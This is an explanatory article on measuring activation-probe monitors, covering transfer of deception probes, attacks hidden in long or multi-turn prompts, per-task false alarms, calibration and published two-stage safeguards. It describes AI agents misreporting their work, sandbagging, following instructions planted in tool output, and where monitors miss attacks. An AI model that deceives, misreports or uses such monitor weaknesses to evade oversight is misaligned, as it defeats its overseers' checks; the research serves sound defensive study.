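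The low score may be due to the roles that MASK assigns. Many of its scenarios cast the model as a spokesperson who is expected to protect an employer. In one, an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it may partly be detecting departures from the role, which would lead it to rank truthful answers as more deceptive than lies on such data.

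The researchers then varied the training prompts, for example to contrast honesty with bluffing or concealment. They chose the best single probe using a few examples from three of the datasets, and it averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108, but this is an upper bound because the choice relied on the test labels. The advantage wasn't all luck, however. The best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12.

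Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of facts in the training statements explained 2.5%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. These percentages depend on how widely each factor varies, but they suggest that a developer gains little by adding more facts while keeping the same two prompts.

Goyal and colleagues found a similar result when they enlarged a training set. They trained probes on lies told on a system prompt's instructions. Their average AUROC was 0.99 on new lies of this kind and 0.67 on other kinds. The probes had access to the reply's text and to activations from several layers. The table gives their AUROCs after training on 3,000 transcripts.

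| New kind of lie | Llama-3.3 70B | Mistral-Small-3.1 24B | Qwen-2.5 72B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a user with harmful intent a different answer than usual | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 | not tested |
| Denies knowledge to a user with harmful intent | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.870 | not tested |
| Contradicts its own established self-description | 0.806 | not tested | not tested | 0.793 |

Going from 100 to 3,000 training transcripts raised the AUROC on the original kind of lie by 0.053 and lowered it on new kinds by an average of 0.027, although transfer improved in 4 of the 11 combinations of model and test set. Most of the added transcripts were further replies about statements already in the training set, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding new kinds of lie.

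An informal replication on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters gave the worst results. It used three datasets from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when probes were tested on the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 over 30 transfers to a different dataset. Although that average is close to the chance level of 0.5, some transfers were far below it. Probes trained on role-playing tended to score honest sandbagging replies as more deceptive than the deceptive ones in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. A 70-billion-parameter model had written all the replies, so the small models were processing lies they had not generated. The two datasets also differed in format, with free-text replies for role-playing and answers to multiple-choice questions for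 sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured the same transfer on one of those five models, Llama-3.1-8B, and got 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They read a deeper layer and used a different selection of examples. Such seemingly minor choices can change a result from reversed to weakly correct, which is a reason to report several layers.

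Larger models don't remove the problem. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four got better at detecting prompted lies as the models became more capable, but the two activation probes did much worse on models they had trained to hide a belief. Results can also vary by model family. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors trained on MASK transferred reasonably well to another deception dataset in Llama models. In Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the truthful replies.

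### Long prompts and the design of the probe

Test data can also differ from training data in length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that surrounded such a request with whole code repositories. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging over tokens fails here because the attack is a tiny share of the tokens. If 500 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 899,500 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because hundreds of thousands of small weights can add up to more than a few large ones.

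Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, so the length of the surrounding text no longer dilutes the attack. The table compares this probe with others.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
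| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Highest window of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention in training, highest single token in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |

The window design did nearly as well on long prompts as an attention probe that was trained on them and cost 22 times as much to train. But taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a long text gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. The probe that used the single highest-scoring token missed no attacks in long prompts but raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts.

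The new design helped less with other changes. It still missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, and 42.5% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story, hardly better than the attention probe's 43.4%. These rates depend on thresholds chosen on other data, so they don't show how much of each failure came from poor ranking rather than a poorly placed threshold. But the improvement on long prompts came without any new training data, so the activations must already have contained a usable signal that the older designs diluted.

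### Does failed transfer mean there is no common representation?

When a probe loses its ranking on a new dataset, the model may represent the property differently there. Alternatively, it may have a representation common to both datasets that the training data did not separate from other features. (Doubtful labels and differences in format can also lower the score.)

Neither a transfer table nor training a probe on both datasets together is enough to distinguish the two explanations. For example, imagine two models with two coordinates each. In model X, the first coordinate always follows truth, while the second changes sign when a sentence is negated. Model Y uses a separate coordinate for each kind of sentence.

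| Statement | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| True, negated | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| False, negated | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements has direction (2, 2) in model X and (2, 0) in model Y. Every negated statement scores 0 in both models, so the AUROC on negated statements is 0.5. Training on both kinds of statement gives (2, 0) for X and (1, 1) for Y, and both probes classify all the statements correctly. Only a test on a third kind of sentence could distinguish the two models. The probe for X should still work on it, while the probe for Y would fail if Y used yet another coordinate for those sentences.

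Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one dataset fails to find them. They are right about directions, but (1, 1) in model Y is also a general direction, and they themselves suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. After removing the general directions, they found others that worked in one dataset and were near chance in the rest, so their model seems to have both general and specific directions.

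Other researchers have argued for separate representations because probe directions from different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues show that this is weak evidence. Most of the 8,192 coordinates barely vary in their data, and differences between probes along those coordinates hardly affect the scores. They compare two directions with

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

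where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure predicted transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so a close relation to AUROC is to be expected. It also requires a probe trained on the test dataset, and therefore can't predict transfer to data without labels.

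Yoo and Skapars looked for a common signal more directly. They represented the activations using the 100 directions along which they varied most in the role-playing data, then searched for a small subset of these directions on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer best. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

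The search used labels from the target dataset, which weakens this evidence. Even if role-playing and sandbagging were unrelated, about half of the 100 directions would have the right sign for sandbagging by chance, and the search could select those. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would show how well it can do by chance. The selected subsets also had little overlap, and no direction appeared in the subsets for all three target datasets.

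A second experiment avoids this objection. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read role-playing examples from both ends of each direction and judge whether the contrast would matter for deception elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 directions the model rated highest scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, without using any target data. This is good evidence that the original probe had missed a signal common to role-playing and insider trading. The gain of 0.056 on sandbagging doesn't settle whether it had also missed a signal common to role-playing and sandbagging.

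The most informative test is to train on many sources and leave an entire source out, as with the third kind of sentence for models X and Y. For truth, Ying and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on simple falsehoods also worked on most of their models with hidden goals. Large models therefore probably have a fairly general representation of factual truth that probes trained on narrow data fail to isolate. The evidence for a general representation of deception is weaker, because the datasets called deceptive range from playing a character to failing a test on purpose, and a model may not represent all of these in the same way. von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in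 which truth varies independently of features such as the assigned role. Such data would make a failed transfer easier to interpret, since the probe could not have relied on the role.

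## Measuring detection at the false-alarm rate that will be used

An AUROC measured on data from a new source still averages over every possible threshold. An operator uses a single threshold, usually one that flags very few harmless texts. Two probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently at such a threshold.

### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class. The negatives have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, and the positives have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_1$. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then also normal, with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2$, so

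$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To flag only a share $f$ of the negatives, the operator puts the threshold at $z_f\,\sigma_0$, where $z_f$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $f$ (2.33 for 1%). The detection rate is then

$$D(f) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - z_f\,\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

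An AUROC of 0.95 fixes $\mu$ at 1.645 times the square root in the first formula, but the two spreads can still vary. The table compares three detectors with this AUROC.

| Spread of the scores | Detection at 10% false alarms | Detection at 1% | Detection at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both classes | 85.2% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Negatives spread twice as widely | 86.8% | 16.5% | 0.6% |
| Positives spread twice as widely | 88.5% | 75.0% | 61.6% |

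The three perform almost equally well at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but at 1% the third catches more than four times as many positives as the second. When the negatives vary widely, a few harmless texts score as high as typical harmful ones, so the threshold has to be set above them. This could easily happen in practice because ordinary traffic is likely to be more varied than a collection of attacks written for a test.

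The problem doesn't depend on normal distributions. False-alarm rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of the ROC plot, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything at 1% or above would have an AUROC of 0.99.

Papers still often lead with AUROC. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports AUROC in its main results and gives detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate in appendices. Those detection rates help, but a 10% false-alarm rate is too high to distinguish the three detectors in the table.

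### When harmful cases are rare

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 60% of the harmful ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the probe flags 60 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. Only 60 of the 10,059 alarms are real, which is about 0.6%.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful cases, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

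$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The same probe at the same threshold gives very different precision as the share of harmful cases changes.

| Share of cases that are harmful | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 37.7% |
| 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

Researchers who test on balanced data will get the precision in the first row, but the operator may get the precision in the last. In that last row, catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 60%, would raise it to 5.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.006%.

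Whether a precision of 0.6% is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. If each alarm suspends an account, the operator wrongly suspends 9,999 users to catch 60. The same probe may be very useful if an alarm only triggers an automatic check that uses little compute.

### Precision-recall curves and partial AUROC

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate (also called recall) as the threshold moves down. The eight texts used earlier to explain AUROC had positives at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and negatives at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold to include each positive in turn gives precisions of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. Their mean, called average precision, is 0.85, and it summarises the curve much as AUROC summarises the ROC curve.

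If each negative occurred 99 times with the same score, the last two precisions would fall to 3/102 and 4/202, and average precision would fall to 0.51. AUROC would stay at 0.8125. Average precision therefore depends on how rare positives are in the test set, so it describes the probe in use only if positives are equally rare there. Random scores give a precision of about $\pi$ at every threshold, so an average precision of 0.3 is bad on balanced data but remarkable when one case in 10,000 is positive.

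A researcher whose test set has the wrong mix can calculate precision for the right one from $D$ and $F$, which don't depend on the mix. But this requires an accurate estimate of $F$. With only 1,000 harmless texts, the researcher can hardly distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.006%, because there would probably be one false alarm or none in either case. The precision values calculated from those two rates would differ by a factor of about nine.

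Partial AUROC keeps the ROC curve but counts only the part up to some maximum false-alarm rate $f_{\max}$. Dividing by the width of that part gives the average detection rate within it:

$$\text{partial AUROC} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}\int_0^{f_{\max}} D(f)\,df.$$

For the eight texts and a maximum of 0.25, the result is 0.5, because the probe catches two of the four positives before its first false alarm. Some software rescales the area so that guessing gives 0.5, so papers need to say which version they use. The measure assumes that the operator will work somewhere in the chosen range and weights every rate in it equally. It doesn't account for the mix of classes, so it can't be used to predict how many alarms will be real. It also depends on very few examples. With 200 negatives and a maximum of 1%, the two highest-scoring negatives determine where the curve lies. If the operator already knows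 the acceptable false-alarm rate, the detection rate at that rate is a more direct measure.

### Counting false alarms per task

An AI agent may give a probe dozens of chances to raise an alarm during one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that the false-alarm rate must be measured over the unit that creates work for an operator, which is usually a whole task that someone must stop or review. On test sets, the rate is usually calculated over rows, such as single requests or steps.

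If a harmless task contains $n$ independent chances of a false alarm, each with probability $p$, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over 5 independent chances, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. To hold the false-alarm rate at 5% per task over 10 chances, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% at each one.

False alarms at different steps of a real task are rarely independent. The rate per task can range from 5%, if the same harmless feature sets off the probe at every step, to 50%, if no two alarms fall in the same task. The researcher therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per row, however many rows they collect. Gao's remedy is to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task, which accounts for any dependence between the steps.

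### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 harmless tasks

An operator can only estimate a threshold's false-alarm rate from a sample of harmless tasks. Gao uses an established statistical method to find how large the sample must be for 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%.

The strictest threshold that a sample can supply is its highest score, with an alarm only for tasks that score above it. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of future harmless tasks exceed it. That can happen only if every task in the sample came from the lower 95% of the distribution, and for $m$ independent tasks the probability of this is $0.95^m$. With 58 tasks it is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.048, so 59 is the smallest sample that is large enough. In general, for a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a tolerated risk of error $\delta$,

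$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

Setting a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes 29 harmless tasks. A 1% rate takes 299, a 0.1% rate takes 2,995, and the 0.006% rate from the earlier example would take about 50,000. Ten attempts at one task count as one task because they are not independent.

With the minimum sample of 59, the threshold is the highest score, which has an expected false-alarm rate of only 1/60, or 1.7%. The operator therefore misses harmful tasks that a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would have caught. Larger samples permit a lower threshold. With 372 harmless requests, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score. The guarantee also assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the sample, which may not be true of real traffic, and it does not cover how many harmful tasks the threshold will catch.

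### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied these ideas to probes in four settings. The audit distinguishes three levels of claim.

1. *Representation accessibility* means that a probe fixed in advance ranks new examples well.
2. *Restricted predictive value* means that adding the probe also improves on a capable monitor that sees only the text available at the same moment, by more than sampling error could explain.
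3. *Alarm-policy validity* means that a threshold chosen on separate data keeps false alarms within budget and catches enough harmful cases, on a test set large enough to show it.

Before testing, the researcher must also specify the target, what a text-only monitor could see, which examples count as the same case, when the probe takes its reading, what counts as one unit for alarms, the competing monitor, the calibration data, and the costs. No detection rate can show whether acting on an alarm does any good, which Gao treats as a separate question.

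| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit for counting alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse, before it starts to reply | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output | One security case, attempted ten times |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task | One task template |

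The high-stakes inputs come from McKenzie and colleagues. Both agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B. In each setting, Gao compared a text-only monitor, an activation probe, and a combination of the two. Gao chose thresholds with 95% confidence for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, and fixed them before the test. Gao also required a detection rate of 80% at both budgets, but noted that this figure is not a universal standard.

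The next table gives the false-alarm and detection rates on the test data. The AgentDojo probe normally used the last token, and a secondary version averaged over the whole request.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms | 5% budget: detected | 10% budget: false alarms | 10% budget: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
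| Models Under Pressure, probe | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| LASR, probe | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| LASR, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, last-token probe | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
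| AgentDojo, averaging probe | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

On high-stakes inputs, an AUROC of 0.957 corresponded to a detection rate of 64% at the 5% false-alarm budget. The detection rate was this low partly because Gao had only 69 harmless inputs for calibration. Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among them, which flagged just 0.7% of the harmless test inputs. At the looser threshold, the combined monitor caught 74.2% with 2.3% false alarms, so it would have caught at least that many at a true false-alarm rate of 5%. More calibration data would help LASR less, since an uncertified 5% threshold raised the probe's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

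Adding activations still improved detection in these two settings. At the 5% budget, the combined monitor's detection rate was 26.5 percentage points higher than the text monitor's on high-stakes inputs (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7) and 10.6 points higher on refusals (7.5 to 13.9). On refusals, and on high-stakes inputs at the 10% budget, the combined monitor caught more than the text monitor with about half as many false alarms, so looser thresholds don't explain the improvement.

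The evidence is better for refusals than for high-stakes inputs. The text monitor for refusals used word features and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the one for high-stakes inputs used only word features. For high-stakes inputs, the gain from the probe alone was also too uncertain to rule out zero. Some of the refusal test requests had appeared in the official training set, but on the 762 that hadn't, the combined monitor still led by 8.3 points at the 5% false-alarm budget.

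### An AUROC of 0.922 and no detections

The most extreme result was on AgentDojo. The averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.922 there, but at the 5% false-alarm budget it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once.

The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases. A case counts as detected if the probe flags any of its unsafe attempts, and as a false alarm if the probe flags any of its safe ones. Because each case included up to ten attempts, the threshold had to exceed the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every calibration case. This threshold was stricter than necessary on the test set, where it produced no false alarms in the 75 cases that contained a safe attempt. A lower threshold might have detected more cases. The last-token probe's threshold was too lenient. It was set for a 10% false-alarm rate but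 produced false alarms in 18.7% of cases.

The detection rate also changed with the number of attempts per case. Gao regrouped the same scores and set new thresholds for each grouping. At the 5% budget, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when each had one attempt, and 2 of 38 when each had ten. Both samples fall short of the 40 unsafe cases planned as the minimum for the main test, so the exact rates are unreliable. But a developer still can't apply a detection rate measured over ten attempts to an agent that tries once.

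An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. At the 5% budget, every detection in AgentDojo came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat program, and so did both of the text monitor's false alarms. Those two false alarms were 14.3% of the safe Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of all safe cases.

In ST-WebAgentBench, the calibration data contained 23 independent harmless templates, fewer than the 29 that a 10% threshold needs, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, and the audit rightly doesn't count this as a success.

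### When a lower AUROC goes with better detection

Gao also trained a version of the LASR monitor to do well on partial AUROC for false-alarm rates between 0 and 10%. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. With false alarms limited to 10%, however, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, while false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing by overall AUROC would have picked the worse alarm. Mistakes in ranking low-scoring requests lower overall AUROC, but they would not make the new version a worse alarm, because those requests lie below any threshold the operator would use.

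This is a single example, and Gao found it after seeing the test results. A similar version designed for the 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment shows that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions, but gives little reason to expect that training on partial AUROC will usually help.

None of the monitors reached the third level of claim. Gao places the monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals at the second level, and the monitors for the two agents at the first. For the agents, adding activations brought no clear gain over text. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors generally fail, because the settings are not a random sample and the agent tests each probed one layer of one small model.

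### Detecting false reports by agents

*AgentDecept* tests probes on agents that misreport their work, for example by claiming to have deleted emails when a quota had blocked the deletion. The researchers replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. One probe was trained to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim contradicted by the record of the agent's actions. A second detector combined three probes, for falsification, concealment and evasive wording, and raised an alarm if any of them did.

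| Detector | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms per turn | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at the strictest setting and all 37 at the loosest, so a small change in the allowed false-alarm rate can make a weak detector look perfect. The combined detector did worse at every setting. It had only two more deceptive runs to find, and with three probes, each harmless turn had three chances to cause a false alarm, which probably forced its thresholds up.

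The table gives detections per run but false alarms per turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 5% per turn would produce at least one alarm in 56% of honest runs, and a rate of 1% would do so in 15%.

The AUROC suggests that the real figures are lower, at least for the stricter settings. If it compares whole runs, as the counts of examples suggest, an AUROC of 0.979 leaves only 0.021 of the plot above the ROC curve. At the 2% setting the probe misses 43.2% of deceptive runs, and it misses at least as many at any stricter threshold. It can therefore flag at most about 0.021/0.432, or 5%, of honest runs at that setting. The AUROC sets no such limit at the loosest setting, where the probe misses nothing, so the 100% detection rate may come with an unacceptable number of false alarms.

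Because GLM was reading another model's transcripts, its activations can't reveal anything the Gemini agent knew but left out of the text. The results measure GLM's ability to recognise a false report, which is useful for monitoring but isn't evidence about deception inside Gemini.

### How a second check changes the budget

An alarm can send the conversation to a second classifier that uses more compute, instead of blocking it. The first stage can then have a much higher false-alarm rate, because a harmless conversation is stopped only when both stages flag it. The final false-alarm rate is the first stage's rate multiplied by the share of its false alarms that the second stage also flags, and the final detection rate is calculated the same way.

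Suppose the detector with equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.95 screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that the second check confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Probe alone, 1% false alarms | Probe alone, 5% false alarms | Probe at 5%, then second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations stopped | 50 | 75 | 68 |
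| Harmless conversations stopped | 9,999 | 49,995 | 500 |
| Share of stopped conversations that are harmful | 0.5% | 0.1% | 12% |

With the second check, the system catches more harmful conversations than the probe alone does at a 1% false-alarm rate, and wrongly stops a twentieth as many harmless ones. But the second classifier has to process about 50,000 conversations. That is practical for an automatic check, but human reviewers would probably need a stricter first stage.

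The calculation depends on how the second check performs on conversations that the probe has flagged. These are harder to classify than average, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low. Stages that make different mistakes work best together, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. But a second check can't recover anything the probe missed, so an attacker needs to get past only one of the two stages.

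Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold design gives a second check only to requests that score between the thresholds. Requests above the upper threshold don't get one, so that threshold must meet the final false-alarm budget by itself.

### What developers publish

Anthropic has released the most complete figures for a two-stage system that uses a probe. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage and refuses 0.05% of all traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. The second stage therefore clears about 109 of every 110 conversations it receives. A probe that refused 5.5% of conversations by itself would be unusable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the arrangement to passing a doubtful request to a manager instead of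 declining it.

The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so the share of traffic that the system wrongly refuses must be lower. But if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, an alarm from an activation probe only pauses the answer, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm that the second check clears therefore only delays the answer. The card reports that the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky cases in a difficult biology test set and 80.6% in a difficult cybersecurity one. It gives no false-alarm rate for these figures and no separate results for the probes, so readers can't work out the probes' detection rate or false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

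OpenAI built the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra on the same system. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. The per-task calculation would predict interruptions to long tasks, because they give monitors more chances to raise a false alarm, but the warning covers all of the model's monitors.

Anthropic's documents for its Claude Fable models describe false alarms mainly by comparison with other models. The classifiers used with the Fable models may not all be probes, but they involve the same choice of threshold. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more blocked harmless requests in exchange for fewer missed harmful ones. When the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request, the system switches to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm does less harm than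 it would if the system refused. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced switches to the weaker model after biology questions by about 85%. That is a large improvement for users, but the switch rates before and after the update remain unknown. The rate could have fallen from 10% of biology questions to 1.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%.

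## Checking whether scores are probabilities and whether thresholds transfer

Researchers use "calibration" for two properties. A probe's probabilities are calibrated if about 90% of the texts that get a probability of 0.9 are positive, and likewise for every other value. A threshold is calibrated if it keeps its intended false-alarm rate on the data an operator applies it to.

A probe can have one property without the other. Suppose its probabilities are accurate on balanced data, and an operator then uses it on conversations of which one in 10,000 is harmful. If harmful and harmless texts still get the same scores as before, any threshold keeps its false-alarm rate, but the probabilities are now far too high. With $\pi$ for the share of positives in the original data and $\pi'$ for the share in use, Bayes' rule gives

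$$\text{true odds} = \text{stated odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A stated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.0001/0.9999 gives about 1 to 1,100, or a probability of 0.09%.

### Measuring the error in a probe's probabilities

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts the test texts into bins by their predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width. The diagram plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average predicted probability. Calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the probabilities are too high.

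Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of texts $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share of positives}_b - \text{average } p_b\big|.$$

ECE doesn't measure whether the probabilities are useful. On balanced data, a probe that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of 0. The Brier score and log loss depend on both calibration and separation. The Brier score is the average squared error:

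$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Log loss is the cross-entropy from logistic regression, measured on new texts and without the weight penalty. Each text adds $-\ln$ of the probability the probe gives its correct label. Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score, and a probe that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the probe gives a positive text a probability of 0.0001, that text adds about 1 to the Brier sum but 9.2 to the log loss sum.

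For the eight texts from the explanation of AUROC, probe A gives the positives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the negatives 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Probe B has the same direction, but its raw scores are five times as large, so the positive that probe A put at 0.3 gets a probability of 0.014, and the negative at 0.7 gets 0.986.

| Measure | Probe A | Probe B | Probe B after Platt scaling |
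|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ECE, two bins | 0 | 0.217 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.246 | 0.175 |
| Log loss | 0.511 | 1.094 | 0.511 |

Probe B's log loss is worse than that of a coin flip, although it ranks the texts exactly as probe A does. Platt scaling repairs this by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on labelled examples that the probe was not trained on:

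$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s + b)}}.$$

If the fit gives $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, probe B's probabilities become the same as probe A's. Platt scaling doesn't change AUROC as long as $a$ is positive, because the scores stay in the same order.

In a similar case, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model writes in its answers. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the written probabilities. When the model wrote a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

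### Why probes become overconfident

Logistic regression chooses the size of the weights as well as their direction. If a direction separates the training examples perfectly, multiplying the weights by a larger number $c$ always lowers the training loss, because every score already has the correct sign:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\big(1+e^{-c\,|s_i|}\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } c \to \infty.$$

Probes often separate their training examples perfectly because activations often have more coordinates than there are examples. With no training mistakes to limit them, the weights grow without bound unless training uses a weight penalty or stops early. When the probe then misclassifies new texts, it assigns extreme probabilities to the wrong answers.

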